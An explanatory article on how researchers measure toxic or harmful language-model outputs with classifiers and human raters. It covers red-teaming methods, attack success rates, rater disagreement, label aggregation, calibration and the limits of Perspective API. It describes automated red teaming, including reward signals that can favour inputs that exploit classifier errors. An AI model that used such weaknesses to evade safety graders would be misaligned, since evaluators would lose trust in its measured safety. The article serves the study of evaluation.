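# Measuring toxicity and dishonesty in language models with classifiers trained on human evaluations

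## What does it mean to measure a language model with a classifier?

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system behave badly. The name comes from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy to expose a plan's weak points, and the practice spread to cybersecurity and then to AI (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). With a language model, the red team looks for prompts that draw out abuse, dangerous instructions or false claims. The prompts can be written by people or by a program, but either way somebody has to decide which responses count as failures.

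A common solution is to use a classifier, a second model that learns from texts people have labelled and then predicts the labels of new ones. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise toxicity (roughly, rude, hateful or threatening language) and falsehood in what language models write. Dishonesty is harder to recognise, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes and the classifier's only input is the text.

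### Why people cannot do all the grading

In a small study, people can judge the results themselves. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke its chatbots. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success at the end of each conversation.

Automated testing can produce more replies than people can judge. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one model wrote test questions for another, and the simplest version of the method produced half a million questions. A person who judged one answer every ten seconds would need almost 1,400 hours to judge them all. Some later attacks require even more judgments. One tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes up to 10,000 attempts at a single harmful request.

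Classifiers cost less than human readers, but they are also used because they are fast. A program that searches for inputs that elicit bad replies needs a numerical score immediately after each attempt to determine whether it is getting closer. If one reply scores 0.62 and the next 0.71, the program can keep whatever it changed in between. A panel of readers couldn't score replies fast enough to guide the search.

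### From a concept to a reported rate

Researchers take several steps to get from the word "toxic" to a finding such as "3% of the model's replies were toxic", and they make a choice at each one. They define the property they want to measure, which measurement theorists call the construct. They ask people to label examples, train a classifier on the labels, and use it to score every new text. Then they pick a threshold above which a score counts as a failure and report the share of texts that score above it.

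In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) measured how common personal attacks were among 63 million comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. They tried several wordings of the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and kept the one on which people agreed most. About ten people then labelled each of some 116,000 comments. A classifier trained on those labels estimated the fraction of people who would call a given comment an attack. With 0.425 as the threshold for counting a comment as an attack, they reported a rate of 0.8% for 2015. To measure a language model, researchers follow much the same steps with the model's outputs in place of the comments.

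Care in the later steps of a measurement cannot correct a mistake in an earlier one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of defining bad behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise and a computer could apply it without error, but the resulting rate would not measure safety.

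The choice of threshold can change the result a good deal. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, called a text toxic if its score exceeded 0.5. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, used a different classifier and a threshold of 0.1. Even if both classifiers gave a sentence a score of 0.3, it would count as a failure only in the second study.

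In red teaming, the final number is usually called the attack success rate. Its denominator may be the number of attempts or the number of goals, where a goal counts as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds. The two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per goal and its rival had one.

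### Kinds of evaluator

Classifiers are one kind of evaluator, a tool that grades outputs automatically. The crudest evaluator is a word list. A program can search a response for slurs or, more often in red teaming, for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". If it finds no refusal phrase, it counts the attack as successful. The program doesn't learn from labels, so whoever writes the list makes every judgement in advance.

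An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into numbers representing its content. A small encoder can learn a particular task through fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an existing network on examples of that task. Casper and colleagues, for instance, trained five RoBERTa encoders and combined them. Such models take little computation to run, which matters when a search runs them constantly.

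A fine-tuned judge works on the same principle but starts from a larger language model of the kind that generates text. Perez and colleagues adapted a model with 1.4 billion parameters to detect offensive replies, and gave it the preceding conversation as well as the reply. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, are similar. They are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Developers use them to screen what goes into and comes out of chatbots, and researchers also use them to evaluate language models.

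The remaining type is the prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that receives written instructions ("rate this response from 1 to 10") but no training on labels for the task. Researchers may still use human labels afterwards to check the judge. *Schützen* (2026), a safety test in Bulgarian and German, tried three versions of its instructions to the judge GPT-4.1 and compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators.

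Encoders, fine-tuned judges and guard models can all learn from human labels, but a given one may not have, so anyone who wants to treat its verdict as a prediction of what people would say has to check where its labels came from. *DT-Guard* (2026) built its guard model by having another language model relabel public safety datasets, comparing the new labels with the original ones and bringing in experts for verification. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a judge on 300 examples constructed with the help of text-similarity formulas.

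These tools began in comment moderation. In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API, a free service for scoring the toxicity of online comments. It grew out of the same collaboration with Wikimedia as *Ex Machina*. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings, had language models continue them, and used Perspective to score the continuations. In 2022 Perez and colleagues used a classifier in an automated red-teaming loop. Language models have since become the usual graders, and researchers sometimes combine several. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that consult retrieved documents, a response counts as unsafe when two of three guard models flag it. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues examine the shutdown in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

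### Error rates and the base rate

Any evaluator can miss real failures and flag harmless texts. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Precision, the share of flagged texts that are real failures, measures how far a reader can trust a flag. It depends on both rates and on prevalence, the true share of failures among the texts examined, which doesn't depend on the evaluator.

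Casper and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier that caught 76% of toxic sentences and wrongly flagged less than 1% of the others. They used an older toxicity classifier instead of humans to label the sentences. Less than 1% of the sentences that the model under test wrote without prompting were toxic. The table rounds the false positive rate and the prevalence to 1% each, then repeats the calculation for a prevalence of 30%.

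| Out of 10,000 outputs | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 3,000 |
| Real failures flagged (76%) | 76 | 2,280 |
| Real failures missed | 24 | 720 |
| Harmless texts | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Harmless texts flagged (1%) | 99 | 70 |
| All flagged texts | 175 | 2,350 |
| Precision | 43% | 97% |
| Reported failure rate | 1.75% | 23.5% |

In the first column, more than half of the flagged texts are harmless, although the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless texts. Harmless texts outnumber failures by 99 to 1, so the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the failures it catches. In the second column, the classifier has the same error rates, but 97% of the texts it flags are failures.

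Both columns describe situations that occur in practice, because a red team deliberately raises the prevalence of failures. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave four language models 538 plain Chinese queries on risky subjects and 8,877 disguised versions of them. Depending on the model, 0.93% to 3.35% of the responses to the plain queries were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% for the disguised ones. A classifier's precision on responses to the plain queries would therefore be a poor guide to its precision on responses to the disguised ones. True and false positive rates carry over more easily, since the first is computed only on failures and the second only on harmless texts, but they can also change if an attack produces unusual-looking text.

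The bottom row of the table shows that the classifier overstates the failure rate when failures are rare and understates it when they are common. Failures are 30 times as frequent in one column as in the other, but the reported rate is only about 13 times as high. A researcher who knows the classifier's two error rates can use them to estimate the true failure rate from the reported one.

Wulczyn and colleagues instead chose the threshold at which missed attacks and false flags cancel out. Their classifier had a true positive rate of 63% and a false positive rate of 0.34%. In 10,000 comments with 90 real attacks, it would miss about 33 and wrongly flag about 34, so the total would be about right even though more than a third of the flags would be wrong. The errors cancel only near the prevalence for which they chose the threshold. If 30% of the comments were attacks and the error rates stayed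 the same, the classifier would flag only about 19% of comments.

### Three jobs for one classifier

The table describes using a classifier to count failures, where errors do limited damage as long as somebody has estimated them. A classifier can also save labour even when its count isn't trustworthy. Where false positives are frequent, Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers treat flagged texts as candidates for people or other classifiers to check. In the table's first column, a person would read 175 texts instead of 10,000 and find 76 real failures. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 24 failures it missed, but would also produce more false alarms to read.

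The same classifier can guide the search. Perez and colleagues trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to increase a reward. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence that the target's reply was offensive. Classifier errors are more dangerous here because a harmless reply wrongly scored as offensive earns as much reward as a truly offensive one, so training can favour questions that trigger the classifier's mistakes.

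A classifier can also be used as a filter, removing the outputs it flags before users see them, or the text it flags before a model trains on it. Ganguli and colleagues used one classifier for both measurement and filtering. They trained it on crowdworkers' choices of the more harmful of two replies, then used its scores to measure how well attacks had worked. In one version of the chatbot, it also ranked sixteen candidate replies, and the crowdworker saw only the two ranked least harmful. Errors have different effects in filtering than in the other uses, because a false positive withholds a harmless answer from a user and a miss lets a harmful one through.

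Casper and colleagues raise an objection to much automated red teaming. If a classifier already recognises a failure, the developer can use that classifier to filter the failure out of the training data or the outputs, so it is unclear what the red team adds.

A filter doesn't change the model. Perez and colleagues used the failures they found to suggest repairs, such as deleting examples from the training data and changing the chatbot's standing instructions. A filter also blocks harmless texts. If 1% of texts were harmful, the classifier in the table would block 99 harmless texts for every 76 harmful ones.

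But the objection still applies to the 24 failures that the classifier misses, where it matters most. Those pass through the filter, and a red team that relies on the same classifier won't find them either. It can find only failures that the filter would have caught anyway, plus false alarms. Casper and colleagues responded by having the red team start without a classifier and build one from the target model's outputs.

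## How are human judgements collected and turned into a classifier?

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) documents all the steps in training classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. The steps are much the same for a chatbot's replies.

### Choosing the texts and the question

Raters cannot read every response, so someone has to choose a sample. A random sample shows how common failures are but contains few of them. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested four language models and found that 1.5% to 3.1% of their responses were harmful. At those rates, 1,000 random responses would include only about 15 to 31 harmful ones for a classifier to learn from.

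Researchers therefore tend to enrich the sample. Hakimi and colleagues started with 277,902 TikTok comments and used a language model to discard those unrelated to immigration. A second model labelled the remaining 25,974. The researchers then drew 5,000 of these for people to read, aiming for a sample in which the model had labelled 40% as hostile. The share of hostile comments in such a sample does not show how common they are on TikTok. Filtering can also keep raters from seeing the kinds of hostility that the filter fails to detect. The researchers checked 500 discarded comments and found none about immigration, but they used a language model for this check too.

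The instructions to raters determine what the classifier measures. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and let crowdworkers decide what it meant, so a classifier trained on their answers predicts what people like them find harmful. If raters apply detailed rules instead, the classifier predicts whether a text breaks those rules. Rules help with awkward cases, such as a chatbot that refuses a request and then fulfils it, or one that gives instructions for a bomb that wouldn't work. Red-teaming practitioners described both cases to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. Without a rule for such cases, each rater decides alone, and the reported failure rate depends on who read those replies.

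The form of the question also affects how much annotators agree. In a first trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked for a single overall judgement of each comment. Agreement was 0.175, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement was then between 0.43 and 0.49 on a closely related statistic.

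### Choosing the raters

Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept the six who passed a test on 50 comments. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, screened their raters afterwards. They had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Such screening removes careless answers, but it can also remove unusual opinions. A rater who calls every conversation safe may be inattentive or hard to offend. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

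In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Those attacks supplied the comparisons that trained the harmlessness classifier, so its scores depend heavily on the opinions of a few dozen people. The researchers also doubted that crowdworkers could judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine without knowing any chemistry. Raters who label falsehoods face the same difficulty, since they may not know whether a claim is true.

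The fewer people rate a text, the more its label depends on chance. Suppose 60% of people would call a text toxic. A random panel of three would reach a majority for "toxic" only 65% of the time, a panel of five 68% of the time, and a panel of 104, the number left in the DICES study after screening, about 98% of the time. Most projects use three to five raters, so many of their closest cases are decided by chance.

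### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is rare, because two people who say "not toxic" almost every time will agree almost every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "toxic" labels but assigned them at random. In the first column of the table, each rater calls 10 of 100 texts toxic. Random labels at that rate would match on "toxic" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and on "not toxic" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

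| Out of 100 texts | Toxic label rare | Toxic label common |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say toxic | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Neither says toxic | 85 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

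Two raters can have a respectable kappa and still report different failure rates. The two annotators in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.57% of responses, with a kappa of 0.664. One marked 161 responses as harmful and the other 103, so the first would report a failure rate 56% higher than the second.

Agreement about toxicity tends to be moderate. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three people labelled each of almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, and averaged 0.42.

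Ganguli and colleagues published an early measurement of rater agreement in red teaming in 2022. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts and rated the attack's success on a five-point scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the attacker, who also rated the attack, was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

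Later studies often report higher agreement, but it varies with the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of responses on a five-point scale, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.799. Raters most often disagreed about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which wouldn't change a count of failures. Alpha was 0.818 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Alpha also falls when nearly all the responses deserve the same rating, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that people found Claude's responses harder to judge.

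*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) gave two annotators a written rubric and responses to plainly harmful requests. The annotators agreed on 182 of 183 "unsafe" labels, for a kappa of 0.963. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a lower kappa of 0.55, but for prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, which were probably difficult for people too. Even so, training a classifier on these labels instead of the dataset's original ones raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811.

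People may barely agree on some categories even when overall agreement is higher. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, agreement on harmfulness was 0.632 (alpha), but agreement on the categories "erasure" and "pity" was only 0.18 and 0.09 (kappa). A failure rate for pity would therefore depend largely on who did the labelling.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement between annotators is error, which better instructions or more annotators will reduce, but some arises because more than one answer is reasonable. Schouten and colleagues asked their annotators to review 47 English comments on which they had agreed about toxicity but often differed about exactly what the comment implied. Many of the differences were alternative answers that the annotators accepted as equally correct, and most of the rest came from different readings that each annotator recognised as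 reasonable. Carelessness explained only part of the disagreement, although the annotators were judging their own work and may have been generous.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features of texts and found that only length had a statistically significant association with human disagreement. People disagreed more about longer texts, so disagreement may be a problem when people grade whole red-teaming conversations.

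Raters can also agree about which texts are worse but set different thresholds. The four raters in *DisaBench* ranked categories of harm almost identically, but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found a similar pattern in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed on about half of the posts, and for 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Of the pairs who disagreed about these posts, 58% had highlighted mostly the same words. These pairs seem to have read the post in the same way but set different thresholds for hate, although three raters per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

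How toxic people find a post depends partly on their beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans about their attitudes and had them rate the same 15 posts: five with swearwords, five in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five that expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the prejudiced posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did more conservative participants (−0.44). Race mattered less, with Black raters giving those posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59.

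The links were weaker for the other posts. Raters who valued tradition found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), while ratings of African American English were almost unrelated to beliefs. Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for general claims, so the researchers ran a second study with 571 posts and 173 raters. It again linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of prejudiced posts, though less strongly. This time, conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

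Such differences between raters may carry over into classifiers. Sap and colleagues compared people's ratings of prejudiced posts with scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), so it is only suggestive.

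Labels also depend on the rater's expertise. In the DICES study, a safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. The expert labelled 30% of conversations unsafe that the crowd considered safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. Using the expert's labels instead of the crowd's therefore raised the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points.

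### Turning votes into training labels

Researchers usually combine several raters' labels by majority vote. If three of five raters call a text toxic, the classifier trains on a "hard" label of 1, the same as if all five had called it toxic. A "soft" label keeps the share of raters who called the text toxic, in this case 0.6.

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its scores fit the labels. For a choice between two labels, the standard loss is cross-entropy:

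L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the classifier's score and y is the label. With a hard label of 1, the second term is zero, so the loss is −ln p. With a soft label of 0.6, the loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). The table gives both losses for the text that three of five raters call toxic.

| Classifier's score | Loss with hard label (1) | Loss with soft label (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
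| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so training pushes the score toward 1 even though two of the five raters found the text harmless. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at a score of 0.6. Training on the five votes as separate hard labels would have the same effect as using the soft label, because the average of their losses equals the soft-label loss.

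A more ambitious approach is to predict each rater's judgement separately. Muhumuza and colleagues compared this with majority labels and soft labels on HateXplain. Their per-rater classifier had a shared encoder with a separate output for each of 106 raters, and they averaged these outputs to get a final answer. All three classifiers were right 80% to 83% of the time on posts where raters had agreed. On disputed posts, accuracy was 58% with either majority or soft labels and 55% with per-rater predictions.

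The researchers conclude that no training method can repair the labels, and they recommend changing the annotation itself, for instance by replacing the categories with a scale of harm from 1 to 5. However, their test was hard on methods that keep the individual votes, because accuracy measures whether a classifier picks one official label, and on a post that split raters two to one, a different third rater could have changed that label. These methods were no more accurate than majority labels, but they gave a better warning that a post was contentious. When the classifiers were wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, their average confidence was 0.71 with majority labels, 0.65 with soft labels and 0.50 with individual raters.

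A classifier can only partly predict from the text alone how much raters will disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) found only a moderate correlation between predicted and actual disagreement over offensive and toxic language. The models often underestimated disagreement on texts where raters held opposing views.

### What a score of 0.7 means

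A toxicity score of 0.7 usually means that about 70% of people would be expected to call the text toxic, though it is often misread as a measure of severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises as toxic should score close to 1. A threat in coded language that only three people in ten understand should score about 0.3, even if it is far worse than the insult.

A score has a precise meaning if the classifier is calibrated, which means that its scores match the actual frequency of the label. For example, about 70% of the texts that a calibrated classifier scores at about 0.7 are labelled "toxic". Researchers check this by grouping labelled texts by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of toxic labels.

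With majority labels from five raters, a calibrated score of 0.7 is the probability that at least three of the five call a text toxic, not the share of people who would. If a particular text has that probability, only about 61% of people would have to consider it toxic. The same score could also describe a mixed group of texts, where people all agree that 70% are toxic and the rest are not. With soft labels, 0.7 is the average share of raters who call texts with that score toxic, but the share for any one text may be higher or lower.

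A classifier can also lose its calibration when it is applied to new material. Suppose a researcher calibrates a classifier on an enriched sample in which 40% of texts are toxic, then applies it to a chatbot whose replies are toxic 1% of the time. Even if toxic texts look the same in both settings, and harmless texts do too, only about 3% of the replies that score 0.7 will be toxic, because harmless replies are much more common. Training methods can also distort scores. Hakimi and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer label, which is a common way to stop a classifier from neglecting it but pushes scores away from the true frequencies.

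A threshold turns a classifier's scores into a count. If the classifier has learned soft labels well, a threshold of 0.5 counts the texts to which most people would object, and a threshold of 0.25 counts those to which at least a quarter would. The choice affects whether a minority's objections are counted. If 30% of people would object to each of a chatbot's replies, the failure rate would be zero with the first threshold and 100% with the second. Averaging the scores instead would give 30%. The harmlessness score of Ganguli and colleagues has no such natural threshold, because it comes from comparisons between two replies and only ranks them.

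Finally, researchers test the classifier on unseen labelled texts. Hakimi and colleagues set aside 1,200 comments with three or six labels each. They used 15% of these to decide when to stop training and the rest for the final test. An outside expert who labelled 120 of the comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3%, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. Test results depend heavily on how many of the texts raters disagree about. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) cites earlier work on offensive tweets in which F1 fell from about 0.91 where all five raters agreed to 0.62 where only three did. A classifier can therefore score well because its test set is easy. Testing on held-out texts from the same source also doesn't measure how the classifier will perform on a different kind of text.

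### Can a language model supply the labels?

Language models can label comments for much less money than human raters. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents for each human label and a tenth of a cent for each label from GPT-5.2. Labelling all 25,974 comments with the model cost $28, while 3,800 human training labels cost $316. The researchers trained four encoders on each set of labels and compared them on the human-labelled test comments. Three of the four did better with the model's labels. The best of these had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 0.77, compared with 0.73 when it was trained on human labels. Automatic labelling also spares workers from reading abuse.

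Yet when people relabelled the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile, they agreed with only 61% of those labels. Such labels could still train a better classifier partly because there were so many of them. When Hakimi and colleagues gave the encoders only 3,800 comments labelled by GPT-5.2, the advantage disappeared for two of the three encoders that had shown it, and the third kept most of it. Each human training label also came from a single person, whereas the test labels combined the votes of three or six people. The experiment therefore shows that many machine labels can beat a smaller number of labels from individual people, but not that they can beat labels from a panel.

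The classifiers trained on the model's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A moderator who sends people only the cases the classifier is unsure about would therefore miss more of these errors. Both language models the researchers tried also flagged far too many comments about border control.

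Automatic labels can also be more consistent than human ones. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote long definitions of harmful categories, one of them more than 300 lines, and gave them to human annotators and to language models from three companies. For requests involving nonviolent crime, three people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models. Where the two groups differed, the researchers found that people had often chosen a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the rules.

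Models with similar training can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. This is partly why Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies. *BabelSafe* (2026) compared a language model's safety labels with those of people given the same written rule. Individual raters agreed with 81.6% of the model's labels overall, but with only 72.6% for responses close to the rule's boundary. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, the language model Gemini agreed with one annotator more closely (a kappa of 0.825) than the two annotators agreed with each other. It agreed with the second annotator about as well as the first one did, so its threshold was effectively the first annotator's.

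Small changes in the set-up can also change a model's labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which minor changes to a prompt altered a model's answers. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how this can affect research that relies on such labels, including research on hate speech. A researcher who was free to choose any model and prompt could reach a wrong statistical conclusion in 96.3% of cases. Limiting the choice to the best models reduced this to 66.5%. The researcher could almost always reach a correct conclusion too, but without human labels would have no good way to tell which conclusion was correct.

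How far a model can replace human raters depends on what the label is meant to measure. A model that carefully applies a written rule may be a better rater than a tired person if "unsafe" means "breaks this rule". But if "toxic" means that people would find a text offensive, the researcher wants to measure people's reactions, which a model can only predict. A single automatic label per text also doesn't show how people's ratings would differ.

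Researchers often divide the labelling between people and language models. Schouten and colleagues had GPT-4o label 125,000 comments for training but used human labels for the test set, so that errors learned from GPT-4o's labels would lower the classifier's test score. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labels each discussion, a second program trained on human labels predicts which of those labels are probably wrong, and people decide only the cases it flags, so they never see the mistakes it misses.

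## How well do toxicity classifiers measure what language models write?

Perspective API, Jigsaw's free toxicity scorer, became the standard tool for grading language models, and researchers have studied its errors more closely than those of other classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined it. 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data, while 83 tested it as a classifier, usually as a baseline for newer ones, and 18 were critiques. Any fault in Perspective therefore affects a good part of the published research on toxic language models.

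### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the discussion. The people who labelled the training data used a broader definition. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, quote their instructions, which covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. Under these instructions, a crude joke that amuses everyone counts as toxic even if it drives no one away. The classifier learned from the labels, so researchers who quote the public definition describe a narrower property than the one they measure.

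It is doubtful that toxic comments reliably make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds, which suggests that toxic posts can also hold people's attention. This test is even harder to apply to a language model completing a sentence, because there is no discussion to leave.

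Perspective also scores each text without its context. At least ten raters labelled each training comment, according to Rieder and Skop, but they didn't see the conversation it came from. If a user asks a chatbot whether some ethnic group is stupid and the chatbot answers "Yes, all of them", the answer isn't offensive when read alone. Perez and colleagues avoided this problem in their red teaming by fine-tuning a judge that also took the preceding conversation as input.

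Perspective may also leave part of a long text unscored. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that it scores only the first 501 characters, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. That is roughly 80 words of English, which covers the short outputs in early tests but not a typical chatbot reply. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test that used Perspective to grade outputs, models could write up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 2,000 characters of English. If the limit applied, an insult in the second half of a long output did not affect its score.

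Jigsaw adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies in a dataset where half the texts were toxic, so they can be wrong for collections with a different share of toxic texts. Gehman and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities because of this adjustment, while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because half the dataset was toxic. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies were toxic and the texts otherwise resembled those in Jigsaw's dataset, a reply that scored 0.9 would have an 8% chance of being toxic. At the usual threshold of 0.5, many of the flagged replies would probably be harmless.

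### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

Much of Perspective's influence on language-model research came through RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, choosing 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model received each first half as a prompt and wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Perspective scored each continuation.

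If t₁ to t₂₅ are the scores of the continuations for one prompt, the two metrics are:

Expected maximum toxicity = average over all prompts of max(t₁, …, t₂₅)

Probability of toxicity = share of prompts for which max(t₁, …, t₂₅) ≥ 0.5

For example, if the highest scores for three prompts are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.5 and the probability of toxicity is one third. Expected maximum toxicity measures how toxic a model's worst outputs are, while the probability of toxicity measures how often a prompt produces at least one output that crosses the threshold.

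GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a 0.88 probability of toxicity after toxic prompts and 0.48 after harmless ones. GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger, did about as badly, at 0.87 and 0.50. The researchers concluded that models can produce toxic text even from harmless prompts.

The 0.48 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations reached the threshold, so it doesn't mean that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) had GPT-2 write one continuation per prompt. After harmless prompts, about 4.2% of continuations reached the threshold. The two studies used different versions of Perspective, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from generating 25 continuations per prompt instead of one.

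Scoring 25 continuations per prompt also gives the classifier 25 chances to make a mistake. If Perspective wrongly flagged a random 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still have a probability of toxicity of 22%. Expected maximum toxicity has a similar weakness, because the highest of the 25 scores tends to belong to the continuation whose toxicity the classifier overestimates most. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* reports both metrics along with the average of all the scores, which is less sensitive to such errors.

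AI companies adopted the test as well. For *GLaM* (2021), Google had a large language model write 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* used ten continuations per prompt, and HELM, a Stanford project that runs many language models through the same tests, used five. If each continuation has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the probability of toxicity is about 40% with 25 continuations, 18% with ten and 10% with five. Readers therefore can't compare two published figures without checking how many continuations each is based on.

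### Do people agree with the scores?

Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. On such comments it had an AUC of 0.97, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 97% of the time. In RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues report that three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's texts, and the correlation between their judgments and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples were small, but one would expect such a drop when a classifier is used on text unlike its training data.

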